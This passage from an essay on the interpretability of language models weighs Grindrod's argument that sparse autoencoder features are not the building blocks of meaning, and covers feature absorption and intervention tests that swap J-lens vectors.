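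The best reply may be that a description can predict behaviour well without matching the mechanism, a point Smith also makes. We can predict what a calculator will display by doing arithmetic, however it represents numbers internally. Similarly, the label "France" is useful if it helps us predict the results of interventions, even if the model has no single component for the concept. This is a good defence of labels as predictive tools, but it doesn't support the claim that a catalogue of labels is complete, because successful predictions about labeled features are weak evidence about knowledge that no feature represents.

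### Are features the building blocks of meaning?

In philosophy of language, *holism* is the view that the meaning of a word depends on its relations to other words. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. On this view, a word's meaning depends on the network of similarities, since two models can use entirely different dimensions and still place the same words close together.

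Sparse autoencoders seem to suggest a rival view, in which meanings are combinations of simpler parts. On this view, the meaning of "king" might consist of features for royalty, masculinity and leadership. An autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding features together, so the features may seem to be the activation's parts.

Grindrod rejects this inference with an analogy. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten vertical strips. We could rebuild many words from a shared set of strips, but a strip wouldn't be part of any word's meaning. Similarly, the features we use to rebuild an activation need not be part of its meaning.

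Many real features also make poor building blocks. Grindrod looks at the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*, for which only four features were noticeably active in a small model. One responds to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", a third to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and the fourth seems to respond to verbs that involve body parts. The "grow" feature captures nearly all of the word's core meaning, so it is more like a second name for the word than a component of it. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean, which should have favoured the building-block view.

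Training for sparsity can also distort categories. If a dictionary has a feature for the name "Lily", it can activate one fewer feature on that name by learning "women's names except Lily" instead of a general feature for women's names. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. Someone who read a few examples might label the second feature "women's names", which would be wrong whenever "Lily" appeared. Newer autoencoders trained to make some features more general reduce the problem, but Grindrod found little sign of basic meanings in a sample of features from these autoencoders either.

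Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, not at a more basic level. But a network requires separate items, and between any two directions there is always a third. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect to find a meaning halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. That seems right for those features, but less so for quantities. Halfway between the representations of 42 and 44 characters, we might well find the representation of 43. Grindrod accepts that some meanings are continuous, such as how tall someone must be to count as "tall".

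The analogy with strips of paper is a good argument against treating accurate reconstruction as proof of meaning, but a much weaker one against features that researchers have tested with interventions. Exchanging two arbitrary strips wouldn't consistently turn facts about France into facts about China, but swapping the J-lens vectors for the two countries did. However, J-lens vectors don't come from an autoencoder, so this result doesn't show that dictionary features are meaningful, and each kind of feature has to be tested separately.

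The J-lens could impose concepts in another way, because it assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary, even if the model doesn't use a corresponding concept. The swaps give us good reason to think the country names match variables in the model, but not to think the number words do.

Grindrod's version of holism also doesn't help much with predicting swaps. We can't infer from France being close to Germany and Italy that the same representation of France is used to find its capital and its language. Smith's idea that meaning depends on use is more helpful because it gives us a reason to examine the later computations that use the feature. An attribution graph can show some of the connections between the feature and these computations on a particular prompt, and repeating a swap across many questions can show which connections are general.
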